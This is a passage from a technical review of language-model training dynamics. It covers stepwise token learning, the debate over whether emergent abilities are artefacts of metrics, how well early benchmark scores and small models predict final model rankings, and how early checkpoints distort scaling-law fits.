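The early model in that example scored 66%, which is 32% of the distance from chance to a perfect score but only 3% of the distance from the frequency baseline. The later model scored 88%, which is 76% of the distance from chance and 66% from the frequency baseline. Measuring from the frequency baseline therefore removes nearly all of the early model's apparent progress but leaves most of the later model's.

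A model can still start using context before its curve crosses the baseline, because the correct answers it gains from context can be offset by new errors on items it would have got right from frequency alone.

### Jumps that an average conceals

Averaging can also make sudden improvements look gradual. Suppose 100 types of token each drop from 10 bits of surprisal to 2 in a single step, one type every thousand steps. The average over all types then falls by only 0.08 bits every thousand steps, which looks like a gentle slope.

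Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for this pattern in real training runs. They recorded the loss on individual tokens in context throughout training and fitted each one with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i \left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i (t - \tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

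Here $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness and $\tau_i$ the step at its centre, called the token's learning time. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Many tokens had early learning times, and progressively fewer had later ones.

To find out how much the timing of learning matters, researchers replaced each token's drop in loss with the same average drop, shifted to the time that token was learned, and added up the results. The sum closely matched the rate at which the model's total loss fell. The match also held when they varied the amount of training data or the model size instead of the training step, in more than 110 runs with up to 6 billion parameters.

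In an experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, a model's overall loss concealed the order in which it learned them. The problems came in ten lengths, all equally common. The model learned the short ones first and the long ones last, while its overall loss fell in nearly a straight line.

The fit alone doesn't prove that tokens are learned in jumps. An S-shaped curve always has a centre, so the method would assign a learning time even to a token that improved slowly. But the timing seems to be a property of the text. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to training samples with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the loss on held-out text then fell about 11% faster. Chang and colleagues had found earlier that sudden changes on a token recur across training runs. A token's curve in one run typically matched its own curve in another run more closely than 99.93%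 of other tokens' curves did.

A sudden drop in loss on one token is not a new ability. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens learned earliest tend to be common or predictable from a short context. Many of the early drops may therefore only reflect the model learning n-gram statistics. Tokens that need a long context are learned later, and code is learned later than books and general web pages.

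A single token may also depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss on each example by direction in parameter space. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on example $x$ between two checkpoints is

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

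where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $t$. Each term multiplies the slope of the loss along one direction $b$ by the distance that training moved the parameters in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curves most strongly, added a correction for this curvature, and grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

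They tested the method on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 358 + 264, for example, the model has to carry a 1 into the tens column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, while the new method produced a group with 97%. In 35.5% of the new method's groups, the breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had a breakthrough that late.

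The purity of the carrying group is better evidence than the 35.5%. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has such a moment. The 35.5% therefore includes any group whose greatest acceleration came late, however small it was. For each direction, the researchers also left out nearly half of the tokens on average, because movement in that direction had made predictions for those tokens worse.

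A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results, with groups that matched grammatical patterns such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Both models are small enough to measure very frequently, every 20 steps in the arithmetic case, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about metrics began with model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In many of its examples, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rises steeply.

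Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the steepness mostly comes from the scoring. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

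"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. That percentage would mean little if nearly all of the tests used those two rules. Rescoring the same outputs gives stronger evidence. When the paper's authors rescored the outputs of LaMDA, a Google model, with a continuous measure called the Brier score, its emergent abilities disappeared.

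Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that real thresholds exist. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. At the same loss, checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters had about the same scores on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of these improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose gradually.

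This threshold remained on both sets of exam questions when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy. The multiple-choice format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. The researchers suggest that the exam questions are harder than the reading test.

The Brier score, which improved even before the threshold, gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. But a model can lower it without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a test has four options, each right equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model is better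 at picking the right answer. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could also have come from spreading probability more evenly across the options.

Both results can be true. Schaeffer and colleagues show that many sudden jumps in performance come from the choice of metric, while Du and colleagues show performance staying flat and then climbing gradually, even under a continuous metric. Neither result establishes what changed inside the models. A smooth rise in partial credit also doesn't prove that a model is learning gradually, because a model can often get the first digit of a sum from the leading digits alone, long before it can carry.

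The threshold of 2.2 is not universal, because it also depends on the training text, tokenization and architecture, all of which Du and colleagues held fixed. Their checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, while Pythia's predictions no longer match the unigram distribution after about 4 billion, so their results concern training much later than the n-gram phase.

### Evidence since the dispute

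Later work supports parts of both positions. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) finds that models of different sizes began to recall earlier sequences at about the same pretraining loss, although the smallest model gained one ability at a somewhat higher loss. Different parts of the task had different loss thresholds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that scores on one set of tests switched abruptly back and forth during pretraining, even when scored as the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one. Scores on ten common benchmarks stayed stable, so the switching was not general noise.

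Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One prompt lists the digits from 1 to 9 and then starts again, stopping at 8. The probability of "9" stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The jump happened at different times in different runs, on average earlier in larger models, and in some of the smaller models it never happened.

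They then ran the checkpoint just before the jump, using attention patterns from the checkpoint just after it in only the 16 heads with the largest individual effects. This recovered most of the later performance. The earlier checkpoint could evidently do nearly everything the task required except produce the right attention patterns. The same approach worked for other tasks, including choosing the unrepeated name.

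This is much better evidence of an internal change than a steep curve, but it has gaps. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so an "abrupt" change could have taken up to 2 billion tokens. The digit prompt also lacks a frequency baseline. "5 6 7 8 9" is a common sequence, and a 5-gram model might well produce the 9. Similarly, a model with a fixed preference for one name could answer a single naming prompt correctly, although Baherwani and colleagues report that their findings hold with several prompts.

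The random timing seems to contradict the finding that tokens have similar learning times in every run. This may be because most tokens in ordinary text depend on statistics that every run picks up early, while a particular prompt may depend on a few heads that form by chance. Averaging the runs would also hide the sudden jumps. If each of ten runs jumps from 0% to 100% at a different checkpoint, the average climbs ten points at a time. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists such split results between runs among the discontinuities that continuous metrics do not remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metrics explain only some reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect changes in a model's mechanisms.

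### Moving the jump to test its cause

If one change during training causes another, delaying the first should delay the second, and preventing the first should prevent the second. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested this on BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The small dog chased a cat", one head might connect "small" to "dog" and another "cat" to "chased". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by finding the best head for each relation and checking how often that head attended most to the correct word.

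In all three of Chen and colleagues' training runs, this measure rose sharply within a short period, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb soon afterwards. The loss dropped steeply over the same 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Both rises remained when they used continuous measures, such as the share of probability assigned to the acceptable sentence. The rises also remained when they replaced training steps with the distance the parameters had travelled, so larger updates don't explain them. The learning-rate warm-up had ended well before either rise.

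The order of the two rises is only suggestive. In fact, a comparison of 25 finished BERT models found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar scores. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss during training:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{BERT}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

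| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Models trained with the penalty throughout did not clearly show either sharp rise. Their loss was also worse, but poor prediction in general doesn't account for the drop in their grammar scores, because the rewarded models had an even worse loss and kept their scores.

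The timing experiments strengthen the case. When Chen and colleagues briefly penalized syntactic attention early in training, it appeared sooner and more strongly after they lifted the penalty. Longer penalties delayed and weakened the rise, and with a long enough penalty it disappeared. Grammar scores consistently rose after syntactic attention did, even when the researchers changed the timing of the rise in attention.

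However, the penalty may have changed more than syntax. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the penalised models attended less to nearby words and seemed to rely more on distant ones. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. The penalised models still scored 67% on BLiMP, and a 5-gram model built from different text scored 61.2%, so syntactic attention may not be necessary for much of the improvement over chance. The experiment supports a claim only about the later part of the rise in grammar scores, in one kind of model that reads words on both sides of a gap.

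### What would establish a transition

A convincing case that a model gained an ability suddenly needs five kinds of evidence. Each rules out a different explanation for the curve.

- Dense checkpoints are necessary to tell a jump from a slope. In Chen and colleagues' ordinary BERT runs, predictions from short and long contexts seemed to improve at the same moment, but they note that the checkpoints may simply have been too far apart to show an order. Chang and colleagues let the gap between checkpoints grow with the step number, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. At step 2,000, their gap is about 150 steps, compared with Pythia's 1,000.
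- Several runs show whether the jump and its timing recur. Researchers should plot the runs separately before averaging them.
- A continuous metric removes jumps that come from thresholds. For a choice between two answers, the logit difference is safer than probability, and plotting it on both kinds of axis takes care of the axis as well.
- A frequency baseline on the same items shows whether an n-gram model could produce the rise.
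- An intervention tests whether the proposed mechanism matters. Ideally it moves the rise earlier or later, and a control shows that equally large but unrelated changes do not.

The first four can establish that a score rose suddenly for reasons other than simple frequency, but they can't establish why it rose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that an S-shaped performance curve is not enough and that researchers need continuous measurements of the model's internals.

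Dahiya and Blondin's study of repeated names comes closest to meeting the whole standard, although its evidence for the mechanism was weakest in the run with closely spaced checkpoints. For most early benchmark curves, researchers have only accuracy scores from a few checkpoints of one run. These scores can show that accuracy rose between two checkpoints, but not that an ability appeared there.

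## Do early benchmark scores predict which model will end up better?

Even when an early score is poor evidence of an ability, it may help a developer decide which of two models to keep training. Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers train small models, or train large ones briefly, and choose the dataset whose model scores highest. They choose architectures and training settings the same way, and may stop a run that seems to be falling behind.

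To find out how often such choices turn out right, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs whose early order matches their final order:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_a-\hat{y}_b)=\operatorname{sign}(y_a-y_b)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is an early score, $y$ a final score and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of all pairs. The early score can come from a partly trained copy of the model or from a smaller model trained on the same data. If four models rank A, B, C, D early on and A, C, B, D at the end, five of the six pairs keep their order, so decision accuracy is 83%. Random guessing would give 50%. Every pair counts equally, so misordering two nearly identical models lowers accuracy as much as misordering two very different ones.

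### How large a gap has to be

On a test with 1,000 four-choice questions, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

If two models guess independently, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and one leads by at least two points in roughly 30% of tests. If one model's true accuracy is 26% and the other's is 25%, the weaker model still scores higher about 30% of the time.

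The gap between two models' scores is less noisy when they tend to get the same questions right. If exactly one of them is right on only 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap falls to about one point. Early models tend to agree, but if they agree only because they have learned the same word frequencies, there may be little real difference between them to find.

Adding questions doesn't remove the variation that comes from training itself. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models several times with different random seeds, and on most tests the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some training corpora. Scores also vary within a run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter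 models. The checkpoints all answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the variation.

### Naming a letter or ranking the answers

A model can also score at chance because of the answer format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, describes two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model has to give the right letter the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option. For example, if the question is what Earth's core mostly consists of, the model has to give the highest probability to "B" in the first format and to "iron", rather than "basalt", "magma" or "quartz", in the second.

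Gu and colleagues tracked the letter and cloze scores of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already useful. After that, the letter score rose past the cloze score, which levelled off. Someone who looked only at the letter score before that point would have concluded that the model knew none of the material.

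The same pattern appears across finished models. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest of 15 models scored near chance when answering with letters but above chance in the cloze format. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and reporting the higher score.

Reporting the higher of a model's scores in two formats works well for finished models but can distort an early training curve. If a model guesses in both formats and the two scores are independent, the higher one averages about 0.8 percentage points above chance on 1,000 questions. The curve can also bend where the reported format changes, so the metric can create an apparent jump.

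More recent work finds that the better format depends mainly on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 finished models in both formats without worked examples. The table shows average accuracy on four of the eight tests.

| Test | Choosing a letter | Ranking the answer texts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
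| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

On a given test, nearly all the models scored higher with the same format. Questions such as "Which of the following …?" need the options in the prompt, while continuing a passage is close to what models do in pretraining. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps between formats, but ten examples did not always close them. If finished models average 34% on HellaSwag with letters and 71% without, an early checkpoint's low score with letters is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

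### Length and word frequency in cloze scores

Ranking the answer texts avoids the problem with letters but brings back biases toward short and common answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. For example, an answer of three tokens with a probability of 0.3 each has a total probability of 0.027, so it ranks below a single-token answer with a probability of 0.1, even though each of its tokens is more likely.

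Normalisation is meant to correct for this. One method divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the longer option the higher score in this example. Another divides by the number of characters, and Gu and colleagues found that it gave the best HellaSwag score for all 15 of their models.

Neither method corrects for unusual wording. "Whirlpool bath" is less common than "bathtub", so a model may prefer "bathtub" whatever the question is. For tests with many such options, Gu and colleagues compare each answer's probability after the question $q$ with its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:", written $u$:

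$$\ln \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid q)}{P(\text{answer} \mid u)}$$

Suppose the question raises the probability of "bathtub" from 2% to 4% and that of "whirlpool bath" from 0.1% to 1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so "whirlpool bath" ranks higher despite its lower probability.

This correction is useful for very early checkpoints because one that used only the previous token could not beat chance. The full prompt also ends in "Answer:", so a bigram model would give each option the same probability in both cases, and every ratio would be 1. Such a checkpoint could beat chance when scores are divided by characters instead, if the right answers on a test tended to contain words that are more common. The ratio can still favour an option merely because it fits the topic of the question, and early models already favour such options to some extent. Gu and colleagues chose their methods by testing finished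 models, so other choices may suit early checkpoints better.

### Signal and noise

Some benchmarks are much better than others at separating models. Heineman and colleagues compared 30 of them, covering knowledge, mathematics and code, using hundreds of models. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the average score:

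$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If a group of models scores between 30% and 36% with an average of 33%, the signal is the 6-point range divided by 33, or 0.18. If the scores at one model's last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise is about 0.015 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

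Measuring noise this way requires no extra training runs. Heineman and colleagues checked the measure against 20 additional 1-billion-parameter runs with different random starts or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints also varied more between runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for random starts and 0.86 for data order) and fluctuated more over all of training (0.95).

Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio explained 63% of its variation between benchmarks. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to how noisy it was. For example, an automatically generated test with about 30,000 questions was noisier than a random 300 questions from ARC Easy. On MMLU, using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Other researchers had found a lot of wrongly labelled questions in many of the subjects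 with the lowest ratios.

Heineman and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise by averaging each model's scores over its last five checkpoints. They used 60-million-parameter models to predict how 1-billion-parameter models would rank on the average of all 30 benchmarks. Averaging the small models' scores over checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 70.7%, and averaging the large models' scores as well raised it to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, the gains were mostly less than one percentage point, and accuracy fell slightly in a few cases.

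These figures come from a continuous score called bits-per-byte, which is the surprisal of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. If a model gives the four-byte answer "iron" a probability of 1/16, the surprisal is 4 bits and the score is 1 bit per byte. Lower scores are better. Replacing the usual scores with bits-per-byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. The table shows results for predicting the order of 1-billion-parameter models from 150-million-parameter ones.

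| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the usual score | Decision accuracy with bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Average score on all 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from predicting a different quantity. Heineman and colleagues use the same metric for the small and large models, so the last column shows how well bits-per-byte in small models predicts bits-per-byte in large ones, but a developer usually wants to know which large model will get more answers right.

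Magnusson and colleagues tested that more directly, using the probability of the correct answer in small models to predict accuracy in large ones. Decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80% for code but stayed near chance for mathematics. It passed 80% for mathematics only when they also scored the large models by answer probability instead of accuracy. The GSM8K result in the table is therefore weak evidence that small-model results predict which large model will solve more problems.

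### Choosing a training corpus

For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Each full run uses about 100 tokens per parameter. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judging models by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests in the cloze format.

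Scores from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better option in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using about 2% of the computation needed for a 1-billion-parameter model. Predictions from trends fitted to several model sizes were no more accurate. Partly trained models were as useful as smaller finished models trained with the same amount of computation, which supports using unfinished runs to make these predictions.

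The average hides large differences between tests. ARC Easy scores ranked the corpora fairly well with 100,000 times less computation than the full-size models needed. HellaSwag gave little information until the models had a certain amount of training. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was uninformative until the full-size models were partway through training.

At small model sizes, the probability of the correct answer predicted the final ranking at least as well as accuracy did. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code tests, continuous scores like this one correctly ranked more than 80% of pairs using 0.01% of the full computation, about enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens.

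The combined probability of all the options, right and wrong, did about as well, even though it can't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that doesn't. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it measures how much text on the subject a model was trained on. An early score can therefore be useful for choosing a corpus even if it isn't evidence that the model can do the task. Accuracy and other scores that penalise wrong answers became the better predictors once the small models used more than about a tenth of the full computation.

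Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used the same 25 corpora in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They gave small models worked solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded how often the next token in the solution was among the five that the small model rated most likely. With extra weight on common tokens, this score got more than 85% of pairs right using about 1/100,000 of the full computation. Benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times more computation than this score to do as well. The 85% figure is somewhat optimistic because this score was the best of 80 they tried on these corpora.

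### Whether this evidence covers the n-gram phase

Most of these results come from models that are past the n-gram phase. A 1-billion-parameter DataDecide run trains on about 100 billion tokens. The suite averages about 30 checkpoints per run, so if they were evenly spaced, the first would come after about 3.3 billion tokens. After that many tokens, Pythia's predictions have almost finished moving away from the unigram distribution.

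It is harder to tell whether the smallest models train past the point where their predictions are closest to the unigram distribution. A 4-million-parameter DataDecide model trains on about 375 million tokens, fewer than Pythia has processed when it reaches that point. But the DataDecide model makes 5,725 updates, and Chang and colleagues' models, which also trained on small batches, reached that point after about 1,000. Small models also continue to depend more on word frequency after training than larger ones do. The models that Patel and colleagues used at 1/100,000 of the computation may therefore still predict much as n-gram models do, although neither study measured this.

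The extra weight on common tokens makes this more plausible. A small model could do well on that score because its corpus has word and phrase statistics similar to those of the worked solutions. The ranking could still be right, since such a corpus may also produce the better large model. Researchers could test this by counting n-grams in each of the 25 corpora and ranking the corpora by how well the counts predict the solutions. If that worked as well as training small models, they could rank corpora with much less compute.

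Other methods deliberately leave out the earliest checkpoints. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, selects tasks partly by how consistently models keep the same order from one checkpoint to the next, but it leaves the start of each series out of the average. Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints is also a weaker requirement than agreement with the final order, because a ranking that changed by one place at a time could score well at every step and still end up reversed.

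### Comparing runs, stopping them and forecasting scores

The evidence is strongest for choosing between datasets when the runs are otherwise identical, but training settings still matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that small models trained at standard learning rates often rank datasets differently from large models. When the small models used learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.92 for all three architectures tested. Every model in DataDecide used a learning rate at least 20 times that threshold.

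Comparing training methods partway through a run is riskier. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimizers (the rules that turn a model's errors into parameter updates) on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate declined, so the optimizer with the lowest loss at an intermediate checkpoint could finish behind another.

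The learning-rate schedule helps to explain this. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that under a cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length of the run. Halfway through a Pythia run, the learning rate is about 55% of its peak, whereas a run planned to be half as long would have reached 10% by then. An optimizer that works well at high learning rates can lead halfway through, while another gains more as the rate falls later.

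Not every training choice has this problem. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) finds that, in a 100-million-parameter model, the ranking of different warm-up lengths mostly held after the learning rate declined. Those comparisons began only after warm-up ended, so they don't support comparing Pythia checkpoints at step 1,000 or earlier.

Stopping weak runs is easier than picking a winner, because a developer can keep several candidates and drop only those far behind. Heineman and colleagues found that, for partly trained 1-billion-parameter models, a running average of scores predicted the final order more accurately than a single checkpoint at almost every point in training. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) studies how to choose which image models to stop training. In its collections of simple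 convolutional networks, keeping the models with the best current accuracy nearly always retained one close to the best. In more varied collections, the best model kept this way ended up 0.064 below the best in the collection on average. Ranking the models by predicted final accuracy instead reduced that gap to 0.0017, mostly because the predictions used the shape of each learning curve.

A developer who plans to fine-tune the model also needs to decide whether to compare checkpoints by their scores before or after fine-tuning. In *No Second Run* (2026), the average benchmark score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 between two checkpoints, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Both changes are small, but a developer who chose by the score before fine-tuning would have kept the checkpoint that did worse afterward.

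Forecasting an absolute score is the hardest of these tasks. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo run to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten tests. Their method, based on worked solutions, missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a method based on loss and 5.5 for one based on the amount of training. But the errors varied widely between tests, and on ARC Easy their method missed by 4.9 points while the loss-based one missed by only 0.1. Fitting the early scores closely did not guarantee a good forecast either. All three methods did so on HellaSwag, yet they missed the final score by 0.3, 9.4 and 10.5 points. These results all come from one training run.

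## Should early checkpoints be used to fit scaling laws?

Developers want to predict the final loss of a large training run before paying for it. They fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses of cheaper models and extrapolate. A single run yields thousands of losses before its final one, so fitting the whole loss curve gives far more data for the same compute. The best evidence favours using most of the curve but leaving out the start. It is much less clear that the start harms the fit because of n-gram learning.

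### What the formula assumes

The usual scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss on text the model has not trained on.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.
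- $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how much loss comes from limited model size and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
- $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for limited data.

Researchers choose $E$, $A$, $\alpha$, $B$ and $\beta$ so that the formula matches the losses they measured. The last term shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in data, so it forms a straight line with slope $-\beta$ on logarithmic axes.

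The start of training doesn't fit this formula. As $D$ approaches zero, $B/D^{\beta}$ grows without limit, but an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. The formula also implies that the gap in loss between two model sizes is the same after any amount of data, because $D$ appears only in the last term. But untrained models of every size have about the same loss, so the gap must grow during training. Including early checkpoints in the fit can therefore distort the estimated effects of both model size and data.

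### A toy example

Suppose a researcher knows $E$ and is studying a model so large that the second term is negligible. The excess loss, meaning the loss above $E$, is 1.0 after 10 billion tokens and 0.5 after 100 billion. Ten times the data halves it, so

$$\beta = \log_{10} \frac{1.0}{0.5} \approx 0.30$$

and the forecast for 1,000 billion tokens is 0.25. The researcher then adds an early checkpoint, which has an excess loss of 4.0 after 1 billion tokens, and draws the line from there to the point at 100 billion. The excess now falls by a factor of eight over two tenfold increases, so $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} 8 \approx 0.45$.

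| Tokens | Excess loss in the example | Line through 10 and 100 billion | Line through 1 and 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 100 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 billion | to be predicted | 0.25 | 0.18 |

If the later trend continues, the early point makes the forecast too optimistic. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of all three points has the same slope and gives a forecast of 0.16.

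In practice, researchers have to estimate $E$ too, and the same early point then causes the opposite error. A curve with $\beta \approx 0.78$ and a limit 0.4 above the true $E$ passes exactly through all three points, but it predicts an excess of 0.42 at 1,000 billion tokens. The error arises because the slowdown after the early drop looks like the loss nearing its limit. So a curve can fit the available points perfectly and still give a bad forecast, and the direction of the error depends on which other parameters the researcher estimates.

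A wrong $\beta$ also leads to bad decisions about how to spend compute. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a fixed budget $C$, the formula gives the lowest loss when

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.30, a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. If the early point raises $\beta$ to 0.45, the formula gives about 16 times the parameters and about 6 times the data.

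In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that data should grow more slowly than model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow about equally. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes a replication that traced most of the difference to a few choices, including the learning rate's warm-up, its later decline, and which parameters to count.

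### The case for a cutoff at 10 billion tokens

The largest test of which checkpoints to use is by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. Leshem Choshen also led the comparison of BLiMP scores with n-gram models, but this is a separate study. It collects losses from 485 models that other groups had trained, in more than 40 families, and fits over 1,000 scaling laws to them. For each family, the researchers set aside the largest model, fitted the formula to the smaller ones, and predicted the largest model's loss. They scored the prediction $\hat{L}$ by its relative error, averaged over several checkpoints of that model:

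$$\text{error} = \frac{|L - \hat{L}|}{L}$$

An error of about 4% is the best anyone can reasonably expect. Repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%, and Choshen and colleagues found no widely adopted change to model training with a reported benefit below 4%. Simple baselines that don't use a scaling law, such as assuming that the largest model will do no better than the smaller ones, had an average error of 18%.

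Fitting the formula to intermediate checkpoints as well as final ones made predictions substantially better. Using final losses alone rarely gave the best result, partly because a family of five models has only five final losses from which to estimate the formula's five constants.

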